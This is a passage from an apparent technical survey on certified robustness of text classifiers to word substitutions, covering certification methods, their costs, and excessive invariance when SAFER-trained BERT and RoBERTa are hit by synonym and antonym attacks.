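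The pattern held across four image datasets, with one small exception. Jovanović and colleagues tested no text models. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues reversed the pattern for convolutional image classifiers by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow local optima. In one comparison, this raised certified accuracy with linear bounds from 90.04% to 91.88%, slightly above the 91.23% from ordinary interval training. Smoothing lowered the interval result to 90.46%, so it helped only the tighter relaxations.

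These results matter for text because both 2019 methods for certifying word changes trained with interval bounds. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network had almost the same accuracy under attack as certified accuracy, so tighter bounds could help it mainly by recovering some of the clean accuracy it lost in training. The image results suggest that this would also need a smoother loss function.

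### What each method costs

The table compares typical results for each family of methods.

| Family | Set covered | Kind of guarantee | Model runs per input | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | any set small enough to test in full | exact | one per rewrite, up to 1.4 million on SST | none |
| Interval bounds | all combinations of listed synonyms | sound but incomplete | about 2 | 8 points |
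| Tighter relaxations | one word's vector moving within a radius | sound but incomplete, with fewer refusals | no fixed number; 11 to 974 seconds for six layers | none required |
| Smoothing by deletion | any few word edits | covers the vote, with a small chance of error | 5,000 | 0.2 to 5.2 points |
| Merged forms | one typo in every word | exact for nearly all texts | one per distinct encoding, often just 1 | 10 points |
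| Embedding regions | sentences whose vectors fall in a box | sound for vectors, with an embedding gap for sentences | one encoder run, then often seconds of solving | about 1 point |
| Sampling | most rewrites from a chosen distribution | average case, with stated confidence | 250 to 26,492 | none |

The accuracy losses come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The interval figure is from Jia and colleagues' IMDB test, the merged-forms figure is Jones and colleagues' average over six tasks, and the embedding figure is from Casadio and colleagues' question datasets.

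Running a small model five thousand times is practical. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues certified an IMDB review with RoBERTa in 3.3 seconds using a fixed deletion rate and in 1.8 seconds using AdaptDel+. Masking took 13.3 seconds because masked copies are as long as the original.

For a large language model, the expense can be prohibitive. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and a message has 300 tokens. One run costs 0.03 cents, and 5,000 full-length runs cost $1.50. For a service with a million messages a day, the daily bill would rise from $300 to $1.5 million.

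Deleting 90% of each message cuts the cost of the copies to 15 cents per message, but if every copy also needs 100 tokens of instructions, the total is 65 cents. If each run also produced a 200-token reply at $5 per million output tokens, the replies would add $5 per message.

An operator can save money with fewer runs by accepting a smaller radius, because 4,000 of the 5,000 runs only estimate the winner's share. With a deletion rate of 90%, a unanimous sample of 4,000 certifies six edits at 95% confidence, and a unanimous sample of 100 certifies five. If the winner has 75% of the votes in a two-label task, the larger sample certifies two edits and the smaller one certifies one. The operator could also classify every message by vote but certify only the important ones, though the vote alone would still need many runs.

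### When a model ignores changes that matter

A model trained to cover too many rewrites can learn to ignore changes that should alter its answer, a fault called excessive invariance. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether training against synonym swaps causes this fault. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random substitutions, then ran two attacks on them. One replaced words with synonyms to change the model's answer. The other replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same.

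In one example, the task was to detect whether two questions about analog and digital systems were duplicates. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one of them reversed its meaning, but BERT still classified the pair as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

The table gives results on the inference task MNLI. Lower success rates are better for both attacks.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
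|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER's training made both models much more resistant to synonym swaps, but also more likely to keep the same answer when a word was replaced with its antonym. BERT's clean accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this damage. Certified accuracy would not reveal it either, because models score higher on it by keeping their answers.

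Some of the antonym substitutions counted as successes are not errors, because an antonym does not always change the correct label. Chen and colleagues give the example of replacing "great" with "bad" to describe the weather in a sentence that still recommends going out. This problem probably does not explain the increase, because they reduced it by leaving out pairs labelled neutral and it also affects the ordinary models. The experiment tested SAFER's training and did not examine certified texts separately.

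Their balanced method trains on both kinds of change. If *d* is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts, it adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

*α* · *d*(original, synonym version) + *β* · max(0, *m* − *d*(original, antonym version)).

The first term pulls synonym versions towards the original, and the second pushes antonym versions at least a distance *m* away. The table shows the better of two variants, which compares the two distances directly. It made antonym attacks much less successful, but it provides no certificate, and synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as they did after SAFER's training.

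Excessive invariance can also lower clean accuracy when the permitted changes are broad enough. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they increased its robustness. They attribute the fall to SAFER's chains of synonyms, which connect many unrelated words.

The danger is greatest in tasks where one word can decide the answer, as in short film reviews and the school mathematics problems that Wang and colleagues used. A long spam email is usually still spam after a dozen edits, so a spam filter can use a much larger radius before its certificates require wrong answers.
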